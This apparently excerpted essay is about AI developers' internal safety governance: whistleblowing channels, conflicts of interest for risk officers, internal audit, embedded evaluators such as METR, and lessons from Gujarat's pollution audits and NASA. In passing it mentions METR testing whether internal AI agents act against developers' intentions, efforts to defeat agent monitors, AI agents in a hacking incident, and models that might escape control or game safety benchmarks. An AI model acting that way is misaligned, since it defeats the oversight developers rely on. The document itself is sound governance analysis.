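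This is probably because managers heard about problems while they could still fix them. Good management could also explain both results, since a well-run company may have trusting employees and few lawsuits regardless of its hotline. Also, most workplace reports concern matters such as harassment or theft, which an investigator can judge more easily than a disputed safety test.

There is little evidence on how much AI companies' staff trust their reporting channels. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of harming their reputations.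 This is only indirect evidence about formal channels, because someone who stays quiet in a meeting might still use an anonymous line. AIWI is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University on barriers to speaking up at six large AI companies, which should be more informative if enough employees respond.

### What Californian and European law require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage severe AI risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection applies even if the danger is not illegal, which partly addresses the 2024 open letter. Large developers must also follow their published safety frameworks, so a breach like the one alleged in August could violate the law as well as company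 policy.

These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. AIWI says it comes with monthly updates for the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, and separate handling of complaints about senior leaders. Under the statute, this means that if an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share the report with that person in the quarterly update.

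That rule covers only who hears about the complaint afterwards, and the act does not require an impartial investigator. The rule also applies only when a complaint accuses an officer or director. A risk officer may not legally count as an officer, and a complaint about a faulty safeguard may not accuse anyone. A developer could probably comply with SB 53 and still send the August complaint to the person who approved the release.

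The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months after that. The directive's preamble says that whoever does this work should be independent and free of conflicts of interest. In smaller companies, it allows that person to hold another post, such as head of compliance or human resources, if they can report directly to the head of the organisation.

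A small company can therefore justify giving the person who receives complaints a second job, but that person still isn't impartial about their own decisions. A head of compliance at a company of 60 people could handle most complaints and pass on the few that concern compliance, but a risk officer who approves every major release would have to pass on most of the serious ones. OpenAI's policy names its compliance team as the impartial function for Europe, which fits the directive better than naming someone who signs off on models. However, the directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields, so a breach of a company's own framework does not automatically qualify.

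Federal protection in the United States was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

### Staff who doubt that models are safe to release

For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

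OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Six days later, it announced its delay.

Two dozen people can't establish how common a view is among thousands of employees, particularly since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article also doesn't show that a complaints channel failed. The companies had not released the models in question, so the staff and their employers were acting the same way on release. Much of the argument was about whether to build such models at all, and an employee can think building them is reckless without alleging a breach of any policy. OpenAI warns its staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That position is convenient for an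 employer, but it is correct, because a company can consider an objection fairly and still decide against it.

A report that nobody answered, or that the person responsible for the decision closed, would be better evidence of failure, but Mills describes neither. The fear about profits is more relevant, because employees who think executives have made up their minds are unlikely to complain to one. Open dissent was still possible at Anthropic, whose alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. A senior researcher can probably write that with less risk than a junior tester.

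The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of breaches because it also depends on how often staff report them. Suppose one developer has 5 breaches a year and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report 10%. Each board will see four complaints. To tell the companies apart, the directors need a second source, such as automatic logs. If the logs show 30 breaches and staff reported two, the directors should ask who received those two reports and why nobody reported the other 28.

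## Who checks the risk officer: internal audit, boards and outside evaluators

Directors who doubt a risk officer's account need someone else to gather the facts. They can ask an internal auditor or an outside evaluator.

### What an internal auditor would look at

Internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model, usually report to an audit committee made up mainly of non-executive directors. The auditors check whether the people who approve releases and repair safeguards have a working procedure and follow it.

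The risk officer and an auditor both monitor, but they examine different things. In the invented case, the officer watches whether the monitoring system catches misuse, and an auditor would examine how the officer reaches that judgement. An auditor who arrived in July might pull ten recent approvals and check which test results each one relied on, which gaps were open that day, and who had agreed to leave them open. The June approval would stand out because the gap dated from March, nobody had set a firm deadline for closing it, and the same person had advised on the approval and signed it. The auditor could notice all of this without judging whether 94% is good enough.

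Schuett also suggests that auditors could interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, or hire a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to see whether the first two lines missed a risk. They could also audit the company's governance, including whether one person's duties conflict. In a second paper from 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett adds that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. The colleague in August could then have complained to someone who had not signed anything.

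The second paper also sets out the limits of audits: they slow work down, senior managers can win the auditors over, and the benefit depends on whether the individual auditors can recognise bad practices. That last limit is probably the most serious at an AI developer, because an auditor with a background in accounting can confirm that a test took place but may not realise that it was too easy.

Limited evidence suggests that internal audit works in general. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not match the actual risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to catching fraud, but fraud leaves a paper trail that a misjudged safety test may not.

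### Which developers have one

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 86% agreed that developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. The respondents also agreed with nearly all the other practices in the survey, and they did not have to give anything up to agree, so the figure is better evidence that the idea was uncontroversial than that anyone had made it a priority.

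Schuett found in 2023 that large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had internal audit teams, but that such teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Smaller AI laboratories usually had no internal audit team. Microsoft stated in its 2025 safety framework that the framework is subject to the company's internal audit, which is more than most developers have published. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) checks how teams carry out the policy, which is second-line monitoring. Anthropic's stock market listing gives it a reason to employ auditors for its accounts, but they could spend years on revenue without reviewing a safety test.

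In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised in an accord with the White House to each have an internal team that checks their safety controls. The promise doesn't show that each company has built such a team, or that the team is independent of the people it checks.

### The EU's four responsibilities

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer than any other official text to specifying who should do what inside a developer. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts and describes an allocation that regulators will presume adequate.

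| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and limits risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping those executives and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
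| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or equivalent, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The restriction on the third role is the Code's version of the banks' ban on dual-hatting. A chief science officer who also monitored risk would not fit it. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, could still comply by giving the monitoring role to another executive. Because the allocation is a safe harbour rather than a requirement, it could also comply by persuading regulators that a different arrangement works equally well. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

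Approving a release is not one of the four responsibilities, but it fits most naturally under ownership, with the executives who build the model. The risk officer would then advise and monitor, much as a data protection officer does. The Code also assigns support and monitoring to the same people, so they review some of their own work and the auditor has to catch what they miss.

### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

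On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
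2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer is the most useful for checking a risk officer, because directors would hear from the auditors as well as from the people under audit. The second layer is weaker than it appears, because the accord calls for independence in the external auditor and the board committee but only for an "internal team" at this layer. A developer could put the risk officer in charge of that team, and the officer would then check controls they had helped design.

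The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms similarly. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has an interest in stricter rules for the trade because Schellman sells AI assurance.

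Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main weakness may be that the first compulsory audit could begin after two more years of releases, when OpenAI put out several frontier models in 2026 alone.

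### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

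Schuett argued in 2023 that external auditors lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits are only snapshots. Evaluators who stay for months and can talk to the staff have less of each problem, but they may also become friends with the people they are evaluating and lose some independence.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR may publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove non-public information. METR may disclose the removal and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information.

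The first big test of these terms came on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

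Readers can check little of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and speeding up rivals could itself be dangerous, but the same reason could be given for redacting much evidence that was merely embarrassing. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

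METR had worked under stricter terms a few weeks earlier. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since an evaluator who sees more also has more to leave out.

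The strongest sign that METR can check the RSO, who helps approve each Risk Report, is that it published a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An employee with the same view might have raised it internally and got no further.

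METR's reviews can also lead Anthropic to change its reports. METR's first review of the February Risk Report found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) explained in May that it then reviewed planned changes and released both versions of its review, with an account of how they differed. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see what the criticism achieved, which they can rarely do when the critic works inside the company.

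METR assessed how dangerous the models were and how fast they were improving, which does not amount to an audit of the RSO. It did not examine how the RSO had handled complaints, or whether anyone had advised on a safeguard and then approved it. METR also has no power to stop a release. Although it takes no fee, it needs Anthropic's permission for access, so a company that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back.

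### Accenture as evaluator and customer

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

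Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator could in principle discover that the person who approved a release was also handling a complaint about it. But no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

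The objection is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Accenture is also a customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh finding could therefore lose Accenture a fee and damage its relationship with a supplier it relies on. Anthropic might also go easy on such a large customer, or expect a favour in return.

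Anthropic has conceded that money for outside evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, and said it was paying directly because neither exists yet. A month later, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet that standard fairly well, apart from its need for access, but it is hard to see how Accenture does.

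Accenture's size offers some protection. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. A scandal could cost the firm far more. Accounting firms have used the same argument to defend selling advice to the companies they audit. But it applies less well to the people doing the work than to the firm, because a partner at Faculty whose whole budget comes from one client may care more about next year's contract than about Accenture's reputation.

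### What other developers have allowed

Other developers have given outsiders access for narrower tasks. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR has also tried to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, and briefly investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face.

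The investigation that followed that incident was closer to the August complaint than a routine evaluation is, because the investigators were examining a failure that had already happened. A company can still accept an investigation of the agents more easily than one of the executive who approved them.

### Paying auditors from a common pool in Gujarat

Whether it matters who pays an auditor is a question researchers can test, and one team has done so with unusual care. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to commission an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 factories. They picked about half at random to stay under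 the old system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for an honest audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of factories and took the same pollution readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

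The technicians also took readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare them with the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the pool paid them. So the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest people.

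Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The factories had reason to expect that the regulator, which could close them, would now see their real emissions.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A developer that adopted pooled payment without the rechecks could not know whether it would work. The result is still much stronger evidence than the studies of accounting firms' fees. A lottery decided which factories got the new system, so the result cannot be explained by cautious factories choosing honest auditors.

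### What carries over to AI

In both the old Gujarat system and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the company selects and pays its evaluator. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that Accenture will slant its findings in Anthropic's favor. Gujarat's auditors competed for small contracts and had little reputation to protect outside the state.

Pooled payment looks like the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on training, and the fund would pay the evaluators. Anthropic has already said it would prefer a similar arrangement.

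Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because very few organisations can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for automating research, whereas Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure soot. If three qualified evaluators served six developers, a lottery would send each evaluator back to the same company every few years, so they would know whom they might have to please next. Evaluators also need months to learn a developer's systems, and reassigning them would waste some of that work.

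Auditors can recheck a risk assessment only if it rests on something they can measure again, as a second technician can remeasure the emissions from a chimney and get nearly the same number. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a safety benchmark may simply have learned to do well on benchmarks.

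Cotra is right about the hardest judgements, but much of a risk officer's work involves plainer facts, such as whether the team finished the required tests before the release, how long a known gap was open, and whether monitoring was on for every customer. A second evaluator could check a random tenth of the officer's answers against the logs, and an officer who knew about the check might be more careful with every answer. The evaluator could also easily recount the twelve missed attempts in March.

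The factories in Gujarat cleaned up because someone could punish them. METR can embarrass a developer, and a board can overrule its executives, but under the accord nobody outside the company can order the company to do anything. Honest reports might therefore change much less than they did in Gujarat, because no one has to act on them.

### What directors can see

Directors have powers that no auditor or evaluator has. Schuett notes that a board can replace the chief executive, block a partnership or change how the company manages risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve some Risk Reports. But to use these powers well, directors need to know when to act, and most of their information comes from the people they supervise.

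The simplest limit on board oversight is time. If a board committee meets four times a year for four hours and spends a quarter of that time on model safety, it has four hours a year to review every release, contract and complaint that the risk officer handles. METR needed eleven weeks for one question. Lack of expertise makes the shortage worse, because a director whose experience is in running a hospital or a bank will spend part of those four hours learning the terminology. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published by the accounting firm EY, encourages more active oversight by boards. EY has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells assurance services that more active directors will need.

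The board papers are the bigger problem, because even an expert with plenty of time can be misled by an accurate one. In June, the officer in the invented case might tell the board, "The monitoring system caught 94% of staged attempts at misuse, and the remaining risk is acceptable." Using the same 200 tests, the officer could equally have written, "Every attempt that got through used the same simple method, and we have not fixed it." Only the second statement gives directors an obvious reason to ask when the fix is due.

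Internal auditors are supposed to help check the risk officer. Schuett describes them as the board's independent ally inside the company, because part-time directors otherwise depend heavily on executives. In practice this means the auditor writes a separate paper, which the officer doesn't edit, and presents it without the officer in the room.

A board can also pay for its own inquiry, as Credit Suisse's did after Archegos, but directors tend to wait until after a loss.

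Directors of a developer with embedded evaluators wouldn't need to wait. Anthropic's redactions limit what METR may publish, and the company's directors are not rival developers, so they could ask METR for a private briefing on the evidence withheld from the public. They could then ask the RSO why the company and its evaluators read the early warning threshold differently.

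## Ways to divide the duties, and what each costs

A developer can assign the duties of advising, approving and enforcing to one person, split them among three people, or choose something in between. The table compares four designs. In all of them, the chief executive can still delay a release for business reasons, as Amodei did in November.

| Design | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule whom | Records |
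|---|---|---|---|
| One officer advises, approves and investigates | The officer | The chief executive or the board can overrule the officer | Advice, approval and findings, all written by the same person |
| The officer advises and monitors; executives approve | The executives | Executives can reject the officer's advice; the board can overrule the executives | The officer's advice and the executives' reasons for rejecting it |
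| The officer has a veto, but neither designs safeguards nor handles complaints | The officer | Only the board can overrule the officer | The safety team's case for release, the officer's decision and any board vote |
| Separate people advise, approve and investigate | The approver | The approver can reject advice; only the board can overrule the approver; nobody can change the investigator's findings, but the board decides what to do about them | Three files by three people |

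### One officer with all three duties

Giving all the duties to one officer needs the fewest people and is the quickest design, because nobody has to brief a second person and staff know whom to call in an emergency. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to this, though the chief executive shares the approval of Risk Reports and staff can take complaints to someone else.

In the invented case, the error begins in March, when the officer decides that the gap can wait because splitting a request takes patience. Nobody else examines that assumption in June, and in August the complaint goes back to the officer. The officer has three chances to notice the mistake, but each requires them to doubt their own assumption.

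Some of the savings may also disappear later. If the directors want a reliable answer to the August complaint, they will have to hire outside investigators at short notice, and those investigators will start out knowing nothing about the monitoring system.

### An officer who advises while executives approve

Under the second design, which resembles the DPO rule, the officer advises, monitors the teams and investigates complaints. Executives decide on releases and remedies.

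The March advice is the same as before. In June the officer reports that the gap is still open, which is easier than refusing to sign and doesn't require withdrawing the March memo. The executives may well release the model anyway, because they have a memo calling the system adequate and customers are waiting. The developer then misses the error again, but the executives have knowingly accepted the risk in writing.

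In August the officer can criticise the June decision freely, perhaps too freely, because blaming the executives draws attention away from the March memo. Someone else therefore has to judge the memo.

American health care has a well-developed version of this design. The inspector general of the US health department, who investigates fraud against government programmes, issued guidance in 2023 for hospitals and other providers that bill those programmes. Under this guidance, according to Goodwin's *A Practical Look at OIG's New Compliance Guidance* (2023), a provider's compliance officer advises the chief executive and the board, develops policies and independently investigates alleged wrongdoing.

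The inspector general therefore accepts one person both advising and investigating, but wants that person kept out of several other functions. Arnold & Porter (2023) explain that the officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. The officer should also not be responsible for treating patients, billing or submitting claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Updated General Compliance Program Guidance*. Compliance should be the officer's only job whenever possible, according to the law firm's summary on JD Supra.

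The reason is close to Davis's definition of a conflict of interest. The inspector general wants the officer to have no other duties that could make it harder to spot and report risks, according to a passage quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights. A company's lawyers may have to defend the conduct the officer is investigating, and an officer who ran billing would be checking their own invoices.

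The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Hall Render notes that the inspector general already largely required this separation in corporate integrity agreements, which companies accept when they settle fraud allegations. These settlements show which combinations of duties a regulator has come to distrust after many investigations, but not how much fraud the separation prevents.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to billing is building and releasing models. A risk officer who approves releases would fail the inspector general's test, but one who advises and investigates would pass. The second result should be treated with some caution, because most health-care fraud presumably concerns what other staff did, whereas many serious complaints at an AI developer will concern a judgement the risk officer helped to make. An officer who both advises and investigates would have to hand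 complaints about their own advice to someone else.

### An officer who can only refuse

Under the third design, a safety team builds the safeguards and makes the case for release. The officer reviews that case and approves or blocks the release. Complaints go to someone else, such as an investigator who answers to the board.

The officer in the invented case would see the twelve failures for the first time in June. With no March memo to defend, they would need perhaps an afternoon to notice that every failure involved the same method. They could then refuse to clear the model until the engineers fix the weakness, which would catch the error before anyone is hurt. An officer who thinks 94% is good enough would still miss the error. The August complaint would then go to an investigator, who could question the officer as a witness.

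An officer with veto power can easily end up designing safeguards. An officer who demands that a particular filter compare all of a user's conversations has chosen the safeguard and will later have to defend it. It would be better for the officer to set a standard, such as catching requests that users split up over two weeks, and let the engineers decide how to meet it.

An officer outside the safety team may miss what the builders see. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle, gives evidence of this from NASA, where safety staff had to choose between rubber-stamping the engineers' analyses and arguing in meetings where the other side almost always had more information.

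The board thought better-equipped outsiders could do the job. It pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks whether rockets are ready to launch for the US Air Force. Aerospace had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and followed each launch from the design stage. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, though some of that difference must come from the rockets and budgets involved rather than the checking. A risk officer would need a much smaller version of this, with a few engineers who can attack the monitoring system themselves instead of only reading about the team's 200 attempts.

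A veto also slows urgent decisions. A developer can avoid the worst delays by letting any engineer on duty restrict or switch off a model, and requiring the officer's clearance only to launch or restore one. Some releases are also urgent, such as a repaired filter, so the officer needs a deputy and could clear routine repairs in advance.

Ordinary releases will still take longer. Suppose an officer reviews 20 releases a year, two of which have a serious gap that the safety team missed. The officer finds one of the gaps but also wrongly delays three sound releases by two weeks each, so stopping one bad release causes six weeks of unnecessary delay a year. That delay is worth it if the gap could help someone make a pathogen, but not if it only lets a model write rude jokes.

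### NASA's technical authority

NASA has spent more than twenty years trying to give engineers power over safety decisions without making them responsible for schedules and costs. The attempt began after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

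The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston had conflicting duties, much like those of an AI risk officer. The manager held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. They organised the safety review before each launch for headquarters and also advised the shuttle programme on safety, so they had to assess their own activities. The programme also decided how much work to "buy" from the centre's safety staff, who depended on the programme for their livelihoods.

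After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office. NASA created one, but its head lacked direct authority, and safety staff still depended on other programmes and centres for money. Congress's audit office criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore wanted a technical authority that would set technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board's *Recommendations* also specified that the authority should be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or programme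 cost.

The authority would still have reviewed some of its own work, because it would have set standards, waived them and checked readiness. The board was more worried about pressure from budgets and launch dates than about self-review.

In 2005 NASA began appointing experts called "technical warrant holders", who each controlled the technical requirements for one field of engineering or one system, such as the shuttle's orbiter. Headquarters paid for their work. They had the same authority as programme managers on questions of human safety, and disagreements went to headquarters.

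That arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Programme managers still did not control it, because the engineers answered to the centre directors and the two chains of command met only at the administrator. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the safety requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. The change brought the authority closer to people who knew the hardware, but some of them also worked on the projects.

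The results are hard to judge. The shuttle flew 22 more times without another fatal accident before it retired in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate, the chance of completing 22 flights safely would have been about 68%.

Seven members of the group that assessed whether NASA had carried out the board's recommendations doubted the reforms from the start. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), they warned that judging NASA's changes one at a time could make it seem to have accomplished more than it had. One of the seven, Susan Helms, now chairs NASA's safety advisory panel.

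Schedules and programme goals still influence safety decisions at NASA. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule while it was carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA later put caution first and sent the capsule home empty, but only after the astronauts had flown on it. According to Aerospace America, an investigation found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden concerns about Starliner's technical problems.

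The panel that Helms chairs returned to the subject in February 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), the panel thought a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. It also worried that departing staff and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight.

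In May, NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, would also become chief engineer. NASA limited the conflict of interest by having the divisions that run missions report directly to the administrator instead. The chief engineer therefore doesn't supervise the missions, but has another very large job as associate administrator. The centre directors still report to the associate administrator, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

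NASA's experience suggests that an independent authority needs continual upkeep. A developer that creates one after a scare should expect later executives to move it, shrink it or combine it with something else, often for sensible reasons.

### Separate people for each duty

Under the fourth design, an adviser works alongside the engineers and reports to the head of safety research. An approver reports to the chief executive and a board committee, and an investigator reports to the board's audit committee.

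This arrangement gives the developer the most chances to catch the error. The March advice may be as mistaken as before, but in April the engineer can tell the adviser about the forgotten test without confessing to an investigator. If the team then runs the test in May, the approver will see in June how easily split requests get through. If the engineer keeps quiet, the twelve failures are still reviewed by an approver who didn't give the March advice. In August, the investigator can criticise the adviser and the approver without criticising their own work.

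The design can also leave a problem with no clear owner, which a single officer would avoid. In June the approver may assume that the adviser has been chasing the engineers about the gap, while the adviser assumes that the approver will ask about it. Something similar happened with Starliner. NASA did not promptly declare the thruster failures a mishap or a close call, a step that would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charles Precourt, a member of the panel, said this left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. NASA reports that the panel has since recommended that the agency require timely declarations.

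The remedy is to make one named person responsible for each decision and to make the handover automatic. The approver alone would be responsible for the June release, even if many people had advised on it. Every known gap would be on a shared list with an owner and a deadline, and any failure of a safeguard in real use would go to the investigator, even if no one complained.

A shortage of experts is harder to solve. If only eight people at a developer can judge whether a monitoring system is adequate, putting three of them in these posts would take more than a third of that expertise away from building safeguards. Expertise is short elsewhere too. SpaceQ reports that the safety panel warned that cuts would shrink NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960 and reduce the technical oversight its Moon missions need.

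Advising, approving and investigating don't need equal expertise. An investigator can ask specialists to explain the tests, so a developer needs rare experts mainly for advice and approval. It can also rotate those experts between roles. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which the Columbia shuttle accident board admired, regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions so that they stay familiar with the work. By 2003 the programme had run reactors for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without an accident. A developer could have an approver return to research after two or three years, provided nobody reviews their own recent work.

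### Terms that protect the post

Dividing the duties on paper does little if the chief executive can dismiss an officer who refuses to sign off. The board should therefore appoint the officer and approve any dismissal, as bank regulators already recommend for chief risk officers. This matters most for an officer with a veto, because every refusal gives someone a reason to want the officer replaced.

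The officer's pay should not depend on launches or the share price. If an officer earning $500,000 a year gets a 20% bonus when a model comes out on time, they stand to gain $100,000 by approving it on schedule. A fixed salary avoids this, but the officer may already own shares from an earlier job at the company. Selling them on appointment would remove most of the financial interest, though hardly any founder would agree to sell. Paying a bonus for each refusal would be just as bad, since it would reward the officer for blocking even sound releases.

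The experience of NASA's safety staff shows why an officer needs a separate budget. If the product team pays for testing, it can stop paying when the results become inconvenient. The officer's budget should cover enough engineers and computing power to repeat important tests, and only the board should be able to cut that budget during the year.

Written reasons are the main protection for an officer who only advises. When executives reject the officer's advice, they should explain why in writing before the release and send both the advice and the explanation to the board. They might have to write, "We are releasing with a known gap because the launch date is fixed." Some executives would rather move the launch date than sign that. Lawyers may object that such a document could be used against the company in court. That is a real risk, but it is also part of why the requirement works.

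Recusal, or stepping out of a case because of a conflict, should be automatic. If a complaint concerns advice or an approval with the officer's name on it, it should go to someone else when it arrives. Letting the officer decide whether they have a conflict would rely on the judgement that is in doubt. The officer should still answer questions, because nobody else knows as much about the March tests.

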